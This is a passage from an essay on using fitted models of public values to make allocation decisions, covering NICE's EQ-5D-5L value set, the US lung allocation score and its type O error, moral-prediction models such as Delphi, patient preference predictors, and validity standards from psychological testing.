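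van Hout and colleagues also pointed to similar value sets from Canada, the Netherlands and Spain. However, all three countries had used the same early version of the interview protocol as England. EuroQol, the organisation behind the questionnaire, had found major data problems in studies using it and stopped the development of new value sets for a year while it revised the protocol. The countries may agree because people everywhere feel much the same about illness, or because the same interview produced the same mistakes.

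NICE asked four independent experts for advice. Manski strongly agreed with the reviewers' broad conclusions and did not find the defence persuasive. Fiebig (2019), in *Expert evaluation of EQ-5D-5L*, thought the two sides needed a sensible middle ground and that some of the criticisms were generic. NICE decided not to use the value set, citing concerns about the data and the modelling, and recommended a new study.

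A critic at the Office of Health Economics, a research organisation, objected that academics who are asked to find shortcomings will always find some. That objection matters because, when the new model was rejected, NICE went on using the older value set, which came from interviews in 1993 and had never had a formal quality check. According to van Hout and colleagues, British studies that used the same methods soon afterwards had failed to reproduce its unusual features. The check of the 2018 model showed that it was poor, but nobody had shown that the older one was better.

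### The replacement

NICE and its partners built checks into the new study. According to NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026), outside experts reviewed the plan before the interviews, inspected the data at agreed points and tested whether the modelling was free of errors and reproducible. A steering group included academics, NICE, the NHS, the health department and EuroQol. Patients and members of the public advised on the study's design and interpretation. Other researchers can now request the data.

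These safeguards directly address the failures of 2018. Checking data during the interviews lets researchers notice confused or careless participants while they can still act. Checking the code before publication spares a health service from choosing between a flawed new model and an old one.

Donna Rowen and colleagues published the result in May 2026. *How Is Health Valued in the United Kingdom?* (2026), a summary from ISPOR, a professional society for health economists, calls it the first definitive UK value set for the five-level questionnaire. The interviewers had questioned a representative sample of the public, 1,200 people according to a NICE board paper (2025).

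The new values are higher than the old ones for almost all states, especially severe ones. *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England* (Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo, 2026) gives the average across all possible states as 0.32 in the new set and 0.14 in the old. One reason is that the old formula subtracted an extra 0.269 whenever a patient had an extreme problem of any kind. A treatment that turned a patient's only extreme problem into a moderate one therefore gained 0.269 on top of the usual credit for the improvement.

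Raising the bottom of the scale has opposite effects on two kinds of drug, as these invented figures show:

| | Old value set | New value set |
|---|---|---|
| **Drug that relieves symptoms for ten years** | | |
| Value of health without and with the drug | 0.30 and 0.60 | 0.50 and 0.70 |
| QALYs gained | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Cost per QALY, if the drug adds £60,000 | £20,000 | £30,000 |
| **Drug that adds two years of life** | | |
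| Value of health in those years | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| QALYs gained | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Cost per QALY, if the drug adds £30,000 | £30,000 | about £23,100 |

When an illness is rated as less bad, a drug that cures it counts for less and a drug that helps patients live longer with it counts for more, even though neither drug's effects on patients have changed.

### Who gains and who loses

Two of the reviewers who had criticised the 2018 model, Hernández Alava and Wailoo, worked with Biz to find out how much this would matter in practice. They took the economic models behind 39 past NICE decisions and replaced the old values with new ones, changing nothing else. Most of the patients had answered the older questionnaire, so the researchers had to estimate their answers to the new one, using a survey in which about 50,000 people had filled in both.

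| Type of medicine | Decisions | Median change in QALYs gained | Median change in cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|
| For cancer | 17 | +13.7% | −12.0% |
| For other conditions, extending life | 11 | +9.6% | −8.8% |
| For other conditions, not extending life | 11 | −37.0% | +58.8% |

All 17 cancer medicines became better value, while the treatments in all 11 bottom-row decisions became worse value. In the middle group, seven improved and four got worse. The sample was not designed to represent all of NICE's work, and 11 decisions are too few to give a precise figure. The direction of the changes is easier to trust than their size, because it follows from the shape of the two value sets. The rejected 2018 model had also produced changes in the same direction.

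An increase of 59% could take a drug from £20,000 per QALY to about £31,800, which is still within NICE's usual range, but it could take a drug at £25,000 to about £39,700, which is above that range. The medicines in the bottom row treat migraine, ulcerative colitis, severe eczema, psoriasis, alopecia, sleep apnoea and similar conditions. About a fifth of the medicines that NICE appraises treat these and other chronic conditions without extending life.

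NICE does not expect much harm to patients' access to these drugs. It points out that most of the treatments gain very few QALYs, so a small price cut can make a large difference. Suppose a drug costs £10,000 but saves £8,000 of other care, adding £2,000 to the NHS's costs. A price cut of £740 would reduce that added cost by 37%, enough to cancel out the typical loss of QALYs. But access depends on what companies are willing to charge, and NICE bases its expectation partly on confidential commercial data that outsiders can't examine.

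The companies are less optimistic. In *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, Lamb (2026) writes for the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry, whose own assessment of 71 appraisals found that patients could lose access to some medicines or face restrictions. The association has an obvious interest in higher prices, but it agrees with NICE on the direction of the effect.

NICE accepts in its equality assessment that the change is likely to have a "disproportionate adverse impact" on some disabled people, including those with conditions such as multiple sclerosis. Others, including people with cancer or pulmonary fibrosis, are likely to gain. There were also signs that younger patients might do worse under the rules giving extra weight to severe disease. In practice, the weighting changed in only two of 57 decisions, one about children with spinal muscular atrophy and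 one about adults with bowel cancer.

NICE responds by training its committees, reminding them that they can be flexible where a treatment reduces health inequalities, and accepting other measures of quality of life when the EQ-5D works badly for a condition. It does not adjust the values themselves. Whether a patient with migraine benefits from this flexibility will depend on each committee.

On 27 August 2026, NICE confirmed that it would adopt the new value set, in a document that Lamb identifies as *Interim methods statement: implementing the EQ-5D-5L value set*. Under the plan NICE had put out for consultation, the new values would apply only to evaluations that begin after the change, and NICE would not reopen past decisions just to apply them. Two similar drugs could therefore get different decisions because one company applied earlier.

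NICE justifies the change by saying that the new values are more accurate. In *Better data for better decisions*, it writes that the old data do not reflect how people think about health today. Attitudes probably have changed since 1993, but so have the interviews, the questionnaire and the statistics. If researchers could not reproduce the old values even in the following years, part of the shift may have little to do with attitudes. People with migraine may be losing priority because the public now minds pain less, or because the old method overstated how much it minded. The second reason would better justify changing the policy, since it would mean that these patients had been getting more priority than the public ever intended. We can't tell which reason is correct from the 39 decisions, because they show only the effects of the new values, not whether those values are right.

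### A score for allocating lungs

NICE's committees can depart from a number they dislike. But a hospital offering a donated lung has only hours, and it works down a list already ranked by the US composite score, which has been in use since March 2023.

Under the previous policy, lungs from an adult donor went first to suitable patients within 250 nautical miles of the donor's hospital, and only then to patients farther away. Within each zone, a score for urgency and expected survival decided the order. A patient 249 miles away could therefore come before a much sicker patient 251 miles away.

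The designers of the new score fitted a mathematical model to the old policy, treating the policy as if it were a participant in a kidney survey. Each ranking of one patient above another counted as a choice. The fitted weights showed how heavily the old policy had counted distance compared with medical need. No committee had voted for that weighting, which was a side effect of drawing a circle on a map. The fitted model made it visible, so people could ask whether they agreed with it.

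To set the new weights, the designers asked transplant staff, patients and others to compare the aims of allocation two at a time and say which mattered more, and by how much. A method called the analytic hierarchy process turns such answers into percentages. Suppose someone says that urgency matters twice as much as helping patients who are hard to match, and that helping those patients matters twice as much as keeping travel short. The weights are then in the ratio 4 to 2 to 1, or about 57%, 29% and 14%.

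These comparisons are quicker than judging dozens of pairs of patients, but their meaning is less clear. Someone who says that urgency matters four times as much as travel has not said how much urgency, or how many miles. A difference of 20 miles and a difference of 2,000 miles are both differences in travel. The answers therefore could not settle the score alone, and the committee responsible for lung policy also looked at simulations of who would get transplants under different weights. It arrived at these:

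| What the score counts | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| Risk of dying without a transplant | 25 |
| Expected survival after a transplant | 25 |
| Being under 18, or having donated an organ | 25 |
| Being hard to match because of blood type, antibodies or height | 15 |
| Ease of getting the lungs to the patient | 10 |

Distance no longer works as a barrier. It costs a patient some points, and a sufficiently urgent patient can make up for them.

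### The patients with type O blood

People with type O blood can normally receive lungs only from type O donors, but type O lungs can go to patients of any blood type. The old policy protected type O patients by offering lungs within each zone first to patients with the donor's blood type. The new score replaced this rule with points, and the simulations were supposed to show whether the points were enough to protect type O patients.

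But the simulation had left out blood-type screening, the step that removes patients who can't safely accept a particular donor's lungs. A simplified example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose 200 patients are waiting, 90 of them with type O blood, and 100 lungs become available, 45 of them from type O donors. Assume that all the patients have equal scores and that the other blood types can share lungs freely. Without screening, type O patients get their proportional share:

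100 × 90 ÷ 200 = 45 lungs

With screening, the 55 lungs from other donors all go to other patients. That leaves 90 type O patients and 55 others competing for the 45 type O lungs:

45 × 90 ÷ 145 = about 28 lungs

In the second result, type O patients receive more than a third fewer transplants, but a committee that saw only the first would think they needed no special help.

After the launch, type O patients received fewer transplants. The transplant network was monitoring results by patient group, including blood type, and noticed the drop within months. Investigators traced it to the simulation, and in September 2023 the network gave type O patients more points. Their transplant rate then recovered.

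Later monitoring of the policy as a whole showed more transplants and fewer deaths on the waiting list than before the change, although lungs now tend to travel farther. The monitoring had no comparison group, and the supply of donated lungs was also changing, so these results can't show how much of the improvement came from the score.

The correction changed a weight, but the committee's mistake was about what the points would do, not about what people value. It had chosen the points for their expected effects, and nobody had decided that type O patients should wait longer.

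### Which check found which fault

The Denver bullet study separated questions of fact and value from the start, because the ballistics experts who rated the bullets had no say over the weights. Anyone who disliked the result could see whether they disagreed with the values or with the ballistics. Before the study, each side had argued for a bullet as a whole, so it was hard to tell whether they disagreed about the facts or about how much a bystander's safety should count.

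The faults in the two health systems can be sorted in the same way:

| Problem | What kind of problem it was | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| Confused answers and unstable estimates in England's 2018 model | A fault in measuring values | Independent reviewers with the raw data and code |
| The old lung policy's heavy weight on distance | A value built into the rules that nobody had openly chosen | A model fitted to the policy's own rankings |
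| Higher costs per QALY for drugs that only improve quality of life | A consequence of the new values, and not necessarily a fault | Re-running 39 past decisions before adoption |
| Fewer transplants for type O patients | A fault in predicting the score's effects | Monitoring by blood type after the launch |

None of the checks could easily have replaced another. A perfect survey of what people value in lung allocation would not have helped type O patients, because the mistake was about which lungs they could receive. Inspecting the simulation's code might have caught the mistake, as reading the code exposed the faults in the English model, but nobody found it until patients had missed transplants.

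Monitoring would probably never have revealed the fault in the English model. If a value set makes mild illness look slightly better than people think it is, some drugs look like worse value than they should and the NHS buys fewer of them, but no patient suffers an unexpected event that someone could trace back to the value set. The type O error was discovered because the network could count transplants and knew roughly how many to expect. Nobody can count how many migraine treatments the public would have wanted to pay for, so a fault in measuring values has to be found by checking the interviews and the code.

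## If the model predicted people perfectly, would that justify following it?

Better interviews, code checks and monitoring can all bring a model closer to what people think. But even if a hospital's kidney model could predict without error which of two patients the public would choose, the hospital would still need a reason to give that patient the kidney.

Written out, the argument for following the model is:

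1. The model predicts that people would judge that patient A should get the kidney.
2. The model's predictions are always correct.
3. Therefore, people would judge that patient A should get the kidney.
4. Therefore, patient A should get the kidney.

Line 3 follows from the first two lines, but line 4 does not follow from line 3, because people can be wrong about who should get a kidney. The argument needs another premise, roughly that a patient should get the kidney if people would judge that they should. Evidence that the model is accurate supports line 2 but not this premise.

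Some people who favour following the model think popular judgement is good evidence of what is right, so a model that predicts it also points to the right answer. Others think people are entitled to have their values govern decisions they share, whether or not those values are correct. When a decision concerns one person who cannot speak, it seems enough that this person would have chosen what the model predicts.

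### Is popular judgement evidence of what is right?

*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) describes Delphi, a language model fitted to about 1.7 million crowdsourced moral judgements on everyday matters, such as running a blender at 5 a.m. Delphi matched the crowd's verdict in 92.8% of held-out cases, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, a general language model of the time. Small changes in a situation could also change its verdict. For example, its verdict on killing a bear was "It's wrong", but its verdict on killing a bear to save a child was "It's OK". If the aim was to please a child, the verdict was again "It's wrong".

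Some of Delphi's mistakes would disappear if it predicted people perfectly. It rated practising the drums as okay at 12:15 p.m. and rude at 12:30, and genocide as okay "if it creates jobs", judgements that hardly anyone shares. Others might remain. Jiang and colleagues combined 38 human rights with 213 social groups to make about 8,000 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi's answers contradicted 1.3% of them overall and 6.1% of those about groups defined by wealth or class. This was partly due to the wording, since the statements could be read as descriptions of how the world is. When the researchers wrote "should have the right" instead, contradictions fell to 0.2%, but they persisted for homeless people and people from North Korea. The researchers blame biases in the data, and a model that perfectly predicted prejudiced people would reproduce their prejudices.

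Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, argue that the whole approach confuses moral questions with questions whose answers can be measured. They recall a contest, described by Francis Galton in 1907, in which people guessed the weight of an ox and the average guess came very close. Anyone can check an ox's weight on a scale, but nobody can check a moral verdict that way. They point out that most people in parts of Europe hold hostile views of Roma, and that slavery wasn't right in earlier centuries just because most people accepted it.

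Jiang and colleagues don't take a side on whether moral questions have objectively true answers. They suggest that if such answers exist, averaging many judgements may approach them, much as averaging many guesses gives a good estimate of the number of marbles in a jar. Whether it does depends on how good the individual judgements are. Suppose a moral question has a right answer and each of 101 people, judging independently, has a 60% chance of finding it. The majority will then be right about 98% of the time. If a widespread prejudice lowers each person's chance to 40%, the majority will be right only about 2% of the time. A hospital could use a perfect predictor to learn what the majority thinks, but not whether the majority is likely to be right.

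Popular judgement is still some evidence of what is right. If a moral theory implied that torturing cats was fine, almost everyone's disagreement would be a good reason to doubt the theory. But a hospital would want the model for contested cases, where there is no such agreement. People on the same side of a contested question have also often learned their view from the same sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached it independently.

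Jiang and colleagues, who built Delphi, do not claim that people should obey it. They say it describes common moral beliefs, much as the World Values Survey does, and that treating those beliefs as correct "requires additional arguments", which they do not give. They also oppose using Delphi to make real decisions. Talat and colleagues reply that a model that produces moral verdicts cannot avoid promoting norms. That seems too strong, because reporting an opinion is not the same as endorsing it. But Delphi's output is simply "It's wrong", whereas a survey would report that most respondents think so. Jiang and colleagues also used Delphi's scores to choose the next sentence in computer-written stories, which was harmless but did let the prediction decide something. Anyone who wants a similar model to decide who gets a kidney will have to provide the additional arguments that Jiang and colleagues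 leave out.

### Reflection as a filter

Talat and colleagues also object that people's moral judgements conflict, and a set of conflicting verdicts can't guide what anyone should do. Jiang and colleagues answer that moral philosophers nearly always start from conflicting judgements and have a method for dealing with them. In *reflective equilibrium*, a term from the philosopher John Rawls, people compare their judgements about particular cases with their general principles, and revise whichever they are less sure of until the two fit together.

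Suppose participants in a kidney survey usually choose the patient who has never drunk heavily, but also say that hospitals should not punish patients for how they have lived. An interviewer points out the conflict and asks whether they would also pass over someone whose kidneys failed after a climbing accident. Most say no. On reflection, they decide that drinking matters only if it is likely to damage the new kidney, so a patient who stopped drinking ten years ago should not get lower priority. A model fitted to their first answers would predict those answers perfectly but still give that patient lower priority, which the participants now think is wrong.

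Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *Computational ethics*, propose a version of this method for AI. Researchers would write moral principles as formulas or code, measure the judgements of experts and the public, and revise the principles or the judgements where they conflict. In one of their examples, an algorithm gives kidneys to patients in better general health. This seems reasonable, but a test shows that it disadvantages poorer patients, who tend to have more illnesses, so the designers have to reconsider the principle.

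Awad and colleagues also describe how to fit a model to what the public would think without ignorance, inattention or bias. Researchers first ask people which features should count and which, such as race, should not. After fitting the weights, they adjust them using experiments on what unbiased participants would choose. Information alone might change some answers, because most people don't know how painful and inconvenient dialysis is.

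Rawls's 1951 proposal relied only on the considered judgements of competent people who knew the facts of the case and had nothing to gain from the outcome. Jiang and colleagues cite that proposal as Delphi's theoretical basis, but they used the crowd's judgements unfiltered. They agree that a model built this way also needs principles of justice to correct it.

Filtered judgements are better evidence than raw ones, but they can still be wrong. Someone who thinks foreigners' lives matter less may hold principles that support that view, leaving no conflict to resolve. People who start from different judgements may also reach different conclusions. In both cases, it helps to reflect with people who disagree, especially those the policy would harm.

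A developer could try to predict the conclusions people would reach after all this reflection. Those conclusions would be a much better target than people's first answers, but predicting them requires data from people who have reflected this way, and kidney surveys rarely collect any. The prediction would also leave out the considerations that changed people's minds, and those considerations make a conclusion reached by reflection more credible than a first impression.

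### Are people entitled to have their values decide?

The argument from entitlement does not depend on who is right. Everyone shares the roads and the supply of donated kidneys, people disagree about how to use them, and no expert has the authority to impose an answer. It therefore seems fair to give everyone a say. We accept this in politics, where we expect citizens to obey laws they voted against. Asking the general public to value states of health rests on much the same idea.

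But majorities are not entitled to everything they want. If most people in a region would put Roma patients at the bottom of the kidney waiting list, a hospital that did so would violate those patients' rights, no matter how accurately it had measured public opinion. A defender of fitted models can accept this and say that the public's values should decide only within limits that protect everyone. That is reasonable, but the limits then come from somewhere other than the model.

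People also disagree about where the limits lie. Awad and colleagues describe a German commission, set up in 2016, that considered which ethical principles should govern driverless cars. It prohibited using victims' ages to decide whom to save, although surveys had found that the public was typically willing to spare the young over the old. The commission was right to overrule the public if choosing by age is unfair discrimination, but had less reason to if it is a fair way of giving everyone a chance at a full life. A survey showing that 80% of people would spare the younger person doesn't settle this, because it doesn't show whether the 80% may impose their view on the older person.

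A poll differs from a decision that people can contest. Talat and colleagues call a moral model derived from existing judgements "populism without democracy", because it appeals to the majority but gives nobody a chance to take part or argue back. Before a vote, people know what they are deciding, and those who would lose by it can try to persuade the rest. Afterwards, they can hold someone responsible and campaign to reverse the result. Visitors to the Moral Machine website judged imaginary crashes without any of these opportunities. Talat and colleagues think moral views improve through this kind of disagreement, and give the abolition of slavery and the growing acceptance of gay people as examples. A model fitted before either change would have predicted the old view and, if people had treated it as an authority, might have helped to preserve it.

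The obvious reply is to predict the vote itself. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) reports a step in this direction, in which researchers fine-tuned six language models to predict which policy proposals from the programmes of the Brazilian politicians Lula and Bolsonaro individual people would prefer. In 21 of 24 comparisons, the models were more accurate than a simple rule based on each person's political orientation. If a later model could predict every ballot, including the effects of the campaign, the count would be the same whether or not anyone voted.

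Correctly predicting that someone would consent is not the same as getting their consent. Suppose a man knows for certain that his neighbour would lend him her car if he asked. If he takes it without asking, she hasn't given him permission, and she could reasonably object even though she would have said yes. Voters could object in the same way to a government that predicted their votes instead of holding an election.

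Voters can also give a model authority. If a public body explained how its kidney model worked, invited objections, adopted it openly and could still withdraw it, the model's decisions would have much the same standing as other public rules. The model's accuracy would be one reason to adopt it, but its authority would come from the public body's decision to do so.

### When the patient cannot be asked

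The neighbour's case looks different if she is unconscious and the man needs her car to drive her to hospital. He can't ask her, so his best guide is what she would have wanted. Doctors face this situation when a patient can no longer make decisions. They usually turn to a surrogate, often a close relative, who is supposed to choose as the patient would have, which is called *substituted judgement*. The right answer here is largely what that one patient would have chosen, so a model that predicted the choice perfectly would come close to meeting the standard.

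Surrogates often predict patients' wishes incorrectly. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) traces the usual accuracy figure, about 68%, to a 2006 review. Many surrogates also find the responsibility very stressful. The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler therefore proposed a patient preference predictor, which would estimate a patient's wishes from surveys of similar people. Brian Earp and others later proposed a personalised version, known as a P4, which would be a language model fine-tuned on the patient's own emails, posts and medical records.

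In *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*, Starke and Jox (2024) criticised the P4 partly because nobody had tested any predictor of this kind. They then helped to test one. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want to be resuscitated if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used demographic facts, another used information likely to be in medical records, and a third added details of personal preferences. All three did better than the participants' own partners, and accuracy reached 70.6%. Comparisons with the 68% accuracy that earlier research found for surrogates need more care. If a study of 12 patients found that a predictor was right 80% of the time, that would be weak evidence that it beats surrogates, because the 68% comes from other surrogates answering other questions.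 With only 12 patients, two or three unusual ones could also change the result noticeably.

These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how much people differ. If 70% of people want resuscitation, a model that predicts "yes" for everyone is right 70% of the time. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) found a similar problem with AI imitations of survey participants. A language model given each person's records was 89.0% as accurate as the participants were when they answered the same questions again, while predicting the average answer to each question reached 92.6%. So a predictor can do well by treating every patient as typical, but then it fails the patients with unusual wishes, who need it most.

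Nobody can fully check the predictions either. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) explain why. The patient may have left no record and can't answer now. Nobody can ask a patient who dies after doctors withhold treatment, and the illness may have changed what a patient who recovers wants. Earp and colleagues say that human surrogates' predictions are just as hard to check. They recommend testing both models and surrogates on healthy people's answers to hypothetical cases and, where possible, on patients who are about to lose the ability to decide. Those tests are worth doing, though the doubts about whether people's hypothetical choices match their real ones apply to them too.

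### Evidence about this patient or about people like her

In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) presents supporters of the P4 with a dilemma. The P4 is supposed to be accurate and to base its prediction on the patient's own values. If a patient's messages show what she would want, her family and doctors can read them and don't need the P4. If they don't, the P4 has to rely on patterns in other people's data, while still sounding like her.

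The fine-tuning also discards useful context. Suppose a patient once wrote, "If I ever end up on a ventilator, just switch me off." Her family would want to know whether she wrote it to her sister last month, after visiting a dying friend, or as a joke 15 years ago. Marchegiani would rather build a search tool that finds such statements and shows them word for word, with the date and source. The family and doctors would then decide what the statements mean.

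The dilemma leaves out cases where there is evidence about a patient's wishes but it is unclear. She may have left 200 remarks about pain, independence and religion, none of which settles whether she would want a ventilator. Research on clinical judgement found that people are often good at seeing which facts matter but bad at combining them, so a model might draw a better conclusion from the remarks than an exhausted family could. Researchers can test whether it would. Marchegiani's proposal has the advantage that the family can see what the conclusion is based on, and a hospital could offer it alongside the model.

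Marchegiani also imagines a P4 that uses the fact that a patient orders Chinese food and watches horror films to predict that she would refuse life support, because other people who do so tend to refuse it. Even if correct, this prediction would not rest on her values. That is a good reason to distrust it in practice, but a less convincing one if we grant perfect accuracy, because ignoring the prediction would then mean giving her treatment she would certainly have refused. Her family could hardly defend that by saying the prediction used the wrong kind of data.

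Starke and Jox think perfect prediction wouldn't be enough, because a prediction can be accurate by pure chance and respecting a patient's autonomy means understanding the patient's reasons, which only another person can do. But doctors respect a patient by following a written advance directive, which can't understand anyone's reasons either. They could treat a reliable prediction as evidence in a similar way. The important difference is that the patient wrote the directive and intended it to be followed.

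Patients could give a predictor the same kind of authority in advance. Earp and colleagues discuss a suggestion that a P4 draft a directive for the patient to correct and approve while still able to. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) had 15 people train an AI agent to represent them in planning future care, and reported 86.7% agreement with it. The remaining disagreements matter less if the person can correct them.

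Without such approval, a hospital would probably want to keep the predictor advisory. Starke and Jox doubt it would stay advisory, because few relatives would feel able to contradict a tool known to be more accurate than they are. Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* adds that relatives might even have a moral or legal duty to follow it, which could prevent them from choosing what they believe is best for the patient now. Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement* that predictors might also help with decisions about a patient's best interests. Using data about other people is less objectionable in such decisions, because they no longer depend only on what this patient would have said.

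For now, these arguments are mostly about future tools. *Patient preference predictors revisited* (2025) reports that no hospital has successfully put such a predictor into practice, and attributes this to designs that don't account for how patients' wishes vary with the setting and over time.

The case for following a perfect predictor is strongest here, but it doesn't carry over to allocating kidneys. Patients A and B would probably each choose to receive the kidney, so predicting both choices perfectly wouldn't help the hospital decide between them.

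### Are people owed reasons?

A patient passed over for a kidney may ask why. If the hospital followed a fitted model because it predicts public opinion, its reason for the decision is that most people would have chosen the other patient. That tells her what other people think, but not what about the two cases justified the decision.

Some models can give more detail. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes a tool that shows which values drive each recommendation. A logistic kidney model could similarly show a patient that the other patient's longer wait added 0.8 to the score and her own two children subtracted 0.5. She could then check whether the hospital had recorded her children correctly. But if she asked why waiting should count for that much, the only answer from the model would be that this weight fits people's choices.

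Reasons matter partly because they give people something to challenge. If the hospital says the other patient came first because he can no longer have dialysis, she can reply that she can't have it either. If it says it favours people who have waited longest, she can object that it didn't count the two years she waited for a referral. Talat and colleagues point out that European data protection law gives people a right to challenge automated decisions that affect their rights or legitimate interests. That right is of little use if nobody can explain what would count as a successful challenge.

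They also worry that nobody is accountable for a model's verdicts. The crowd workers who judged Delphi's cases could have defended their own answers, but they had no control over what the model did with those answers, and the model can't defend its verdicts.

Defenders of fitted models can point out that people often give no reasons for their decisions either. A surgeon woken at 3 a.m. may just pick a patient, juries in many countries don't explain their verdicts, and voters never have to explain their votes. Awad and colleagues note that when people do explain themselves, their explanations are "only sometimes accurate". Starke and Jox, who criticize the P4, also warn against holding machines to a higher standard than people.

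This reply is weak because patients need a justification for the decision, not a true account of what went on in the decider's head, which neither surgeons nor neural networks can reliably give. A justification consists of considerations that support the decision and that someone is prepared to defend. A surgeon can offer one even if he doesn't remember exactly what he was thinking at 3 a.m. If he has no justification, or if it turns out to be that he liked the other patient more, the hospital can discipline him and change its procedures. His failure to justify the decision would be a fault in it, and building the same failure into a machine would spread the fault to every case.

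When we do let people decide without giving reasons, other safeguards usually make up for it. Jurors hear evidence and arguments from both sides in open court, and the defendant can appeal. Voters have to live under the government they choose, they can replace it, and courts can protect the minority from it. A hospital could also add safeguards to a fitted model by publishing the weights, defending each one in public, and letting patients appeal to people who can change the decision. It would have to argue, for instance, that patients who have waited a long time deserve priority because waiting wears them down. The survey could support that argument by showing that many people find it convincing, but could not replace it.

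A hospital also doesn't owe patients a reason for every decision. If two patients have equally strong claims, the hospital can toss a coin, and the loser has no complaint as long as the toss was fair. A fitted model that breaks such ties needs less justification than one that overrides real differences, but the hospital still has to justify using it instead of a coin. If the model always picks the younger of two otherwise equal patients, the hospital owes the older one an explanation of why age should decide.

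## What would the standards of psychological testing demand before each use?

A hospital could use the same fitted weights to break ties between kidney patients with equal medical claims, or to rank its whole waiting list. Psychologists who design tests would want separate evidence for each use, because in their view one can validate only a particular interpretation and use of a test's scores, not the test itself.

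Suppose a school has good evidence that a mathematics test shows which pupils have learned this year's material. It would need more evidence before using the scores to choose next year's advanced class, and different evidence before using them to judge its teachers. Similarly, calling the kidney model "valid" means little without saying what its scores are supposed to measure and how the hospital will use them.

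### Messick's six aspects

Samuel Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, treats validity as one overall judgement about how well evidence and theory support the conclusions and actions that people base on scores. By "score" he means any summary of consistent behaviour, including the behaviour of groups, so the weights from a kidney survey qualify. He divides validity into six aspects so that nobody overlooks one:

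| Aspect | What it concerns | A question for the kidney survey |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Whether the questions cover the attribute | Do the pairs include what people think matters, such as dependents? |
| Substantive | Whether people answer by the process the test assumes | Do participants compare the patients' claims, or just pick the first patient on the screen? |
| Structural | Whether the scoring matches the attribute | Should a long wait be able to make up for any loss of life-years, as it can when points are added? |
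| Generalisability | Whether scores mean the same across tasks, times and groups | Would other pairs, another week or other people give similar weights? |
| External | Whether scores relate to other measures as expected | Do the weights match what the same people say in interviews? |
| Consequential | What the scores imply about values, and what happens when people use them | Who waits longer because of the model, and why? |

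Messick allows researchers who can't compare scores with a criterion to rely more on other evidence, as long as the whole argument is convincing. Researchers testing a kidney model need that allowance, because there is no criterion for who should have received the kidney.

### Do consequences belong to validity?

Messick held that a bad consequence counts against a test's validity only if it comes from a fault in the measurement. Suppose childless patients wait two years longer under the kidney model. If participants favoured parents only to seem kind, the survey measured the wrong thing, and the longer wait counts against its validity. If they sincerely believe that parents should come first, the survey measured what it was meant to, and the longer wait is a problem of social policy.

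Cizek (2015), in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, argues that what scores mean and whether to use them are separate questions that shouldn't both be treated as validity. Strong evidence on one cannot make up for weak evidence on the other. If a compulsory biology exam led more students to stay in school, that would be a reason to keep it, but it wouldn't show that the exam measures knowledge of biology. Cizek adds that nobody has produced the single combined judgement that Messick called for.

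He accepts that consequences occasionally reveal what a test measures. In one experiment, men packed golf balls more slowly than women because the assembly line was too close for people with long arms. The men's poor results showed that the test partly measured arm length.

This dispute makes little difference to how much evidence a hospital needs, since both men would want to know a model's effects before anyone relied on it. But Cizek's version suits fitted moral models better, because a hospital that treats meaning and use as one question may assume that having measured the public's values well, it should follow them.

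### The joint testing Standards

Three American organisations, for educational research (AERA), psychology (APA) and educational measurement (NCME), have published testing standards together since 1966, according to NCME's *Testing Standards*. The 2014 edition of the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* requires a developer to state what the scores mean, whom the test is for and how people should use it, and to give evidence for each intended use. The evidence can concern the test's content, how people arrive at their answers, how the answers relate to one another, how scores relate to other measures, and the consequences of testing. Anyone who uses the scores in a new way has to justify that use. Uses with higher stakes may require stronger evidence.

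Good evidence of validity is necessary but not sufficient to justify using a test. The Standards give the example of a school district that tests children's readiness for kindergarten and turns away those with low scores. The scores may correctly predict who will do well there, but the children with low scores might gain the most from attending, so the district needs evidence about that before it excludes them.

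A joint committee was still revising the 2014 edition in 2026, when AERA and NCME held three sessions to describe proposed changes and hear members' concerns.

The Standards fit a kidney survey imperfectly. The person who takes a test is usually the one affected by the result, and a student who does badly can often retake it. In a kidney survey, the participants' answers affect patients, who had no part in producing the scores, and that is a reason to ask for more evidence.

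### From tests to algorithms

*A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) applies these ideas to algorithms that help officials decide, for example, whether to investigate a report of child neglect. It describes three kinds of mismatch. An algorithm may use attributes with no plausible link to what it predicts, as when someone claims to detect criminals from photographs of faces. It may predict the wrong target, such as who will be arrested again instead of who will commit another crime. Or its data may come from the wrong population, as when a lender sees who defaults only among the applicants it approved.

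Coston and colleagues sketch questions for an organisation to answer in writing, including what its staff would ask an oracle that knew the future. A child welfare agency might ask whether a child will come to harm in the next year. It could then compare that question with what its records contain, such as whether anyone reported the family again. For kidney allocation, even an oracle could not supply the missing criterion.

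They also criticise checklists of everything a team must do before release, because using one presumes that the release will happen. Their own questions start with whether an algorithm is appropriate at all. They had not yet tried the questions with agencies, and they stress that good answers would not be enough to justify an algorithm.

Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, interviewed 15 data scientists in education and healthcare, who balanced validity against simplicity, predictability, portability and available resources. When a target was hard to predict, they sometimes replaced it with another. High accuracy can therefore mean that a team chose a target that was easy to predict. For example, a hospital team could raise its model's accuracy by removing the coin-flip option from its survey, but then it would no longer record people's doubts.

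### Kane's chain of inferences

Messick's six aspects don't tell a hospital which evidence to collect first. The testing theorist Michael Kane proposed writing out every assumption between a person's answers and the final decision, and then testing the doubtful ones. *Validation of educational assessments* describes four links:

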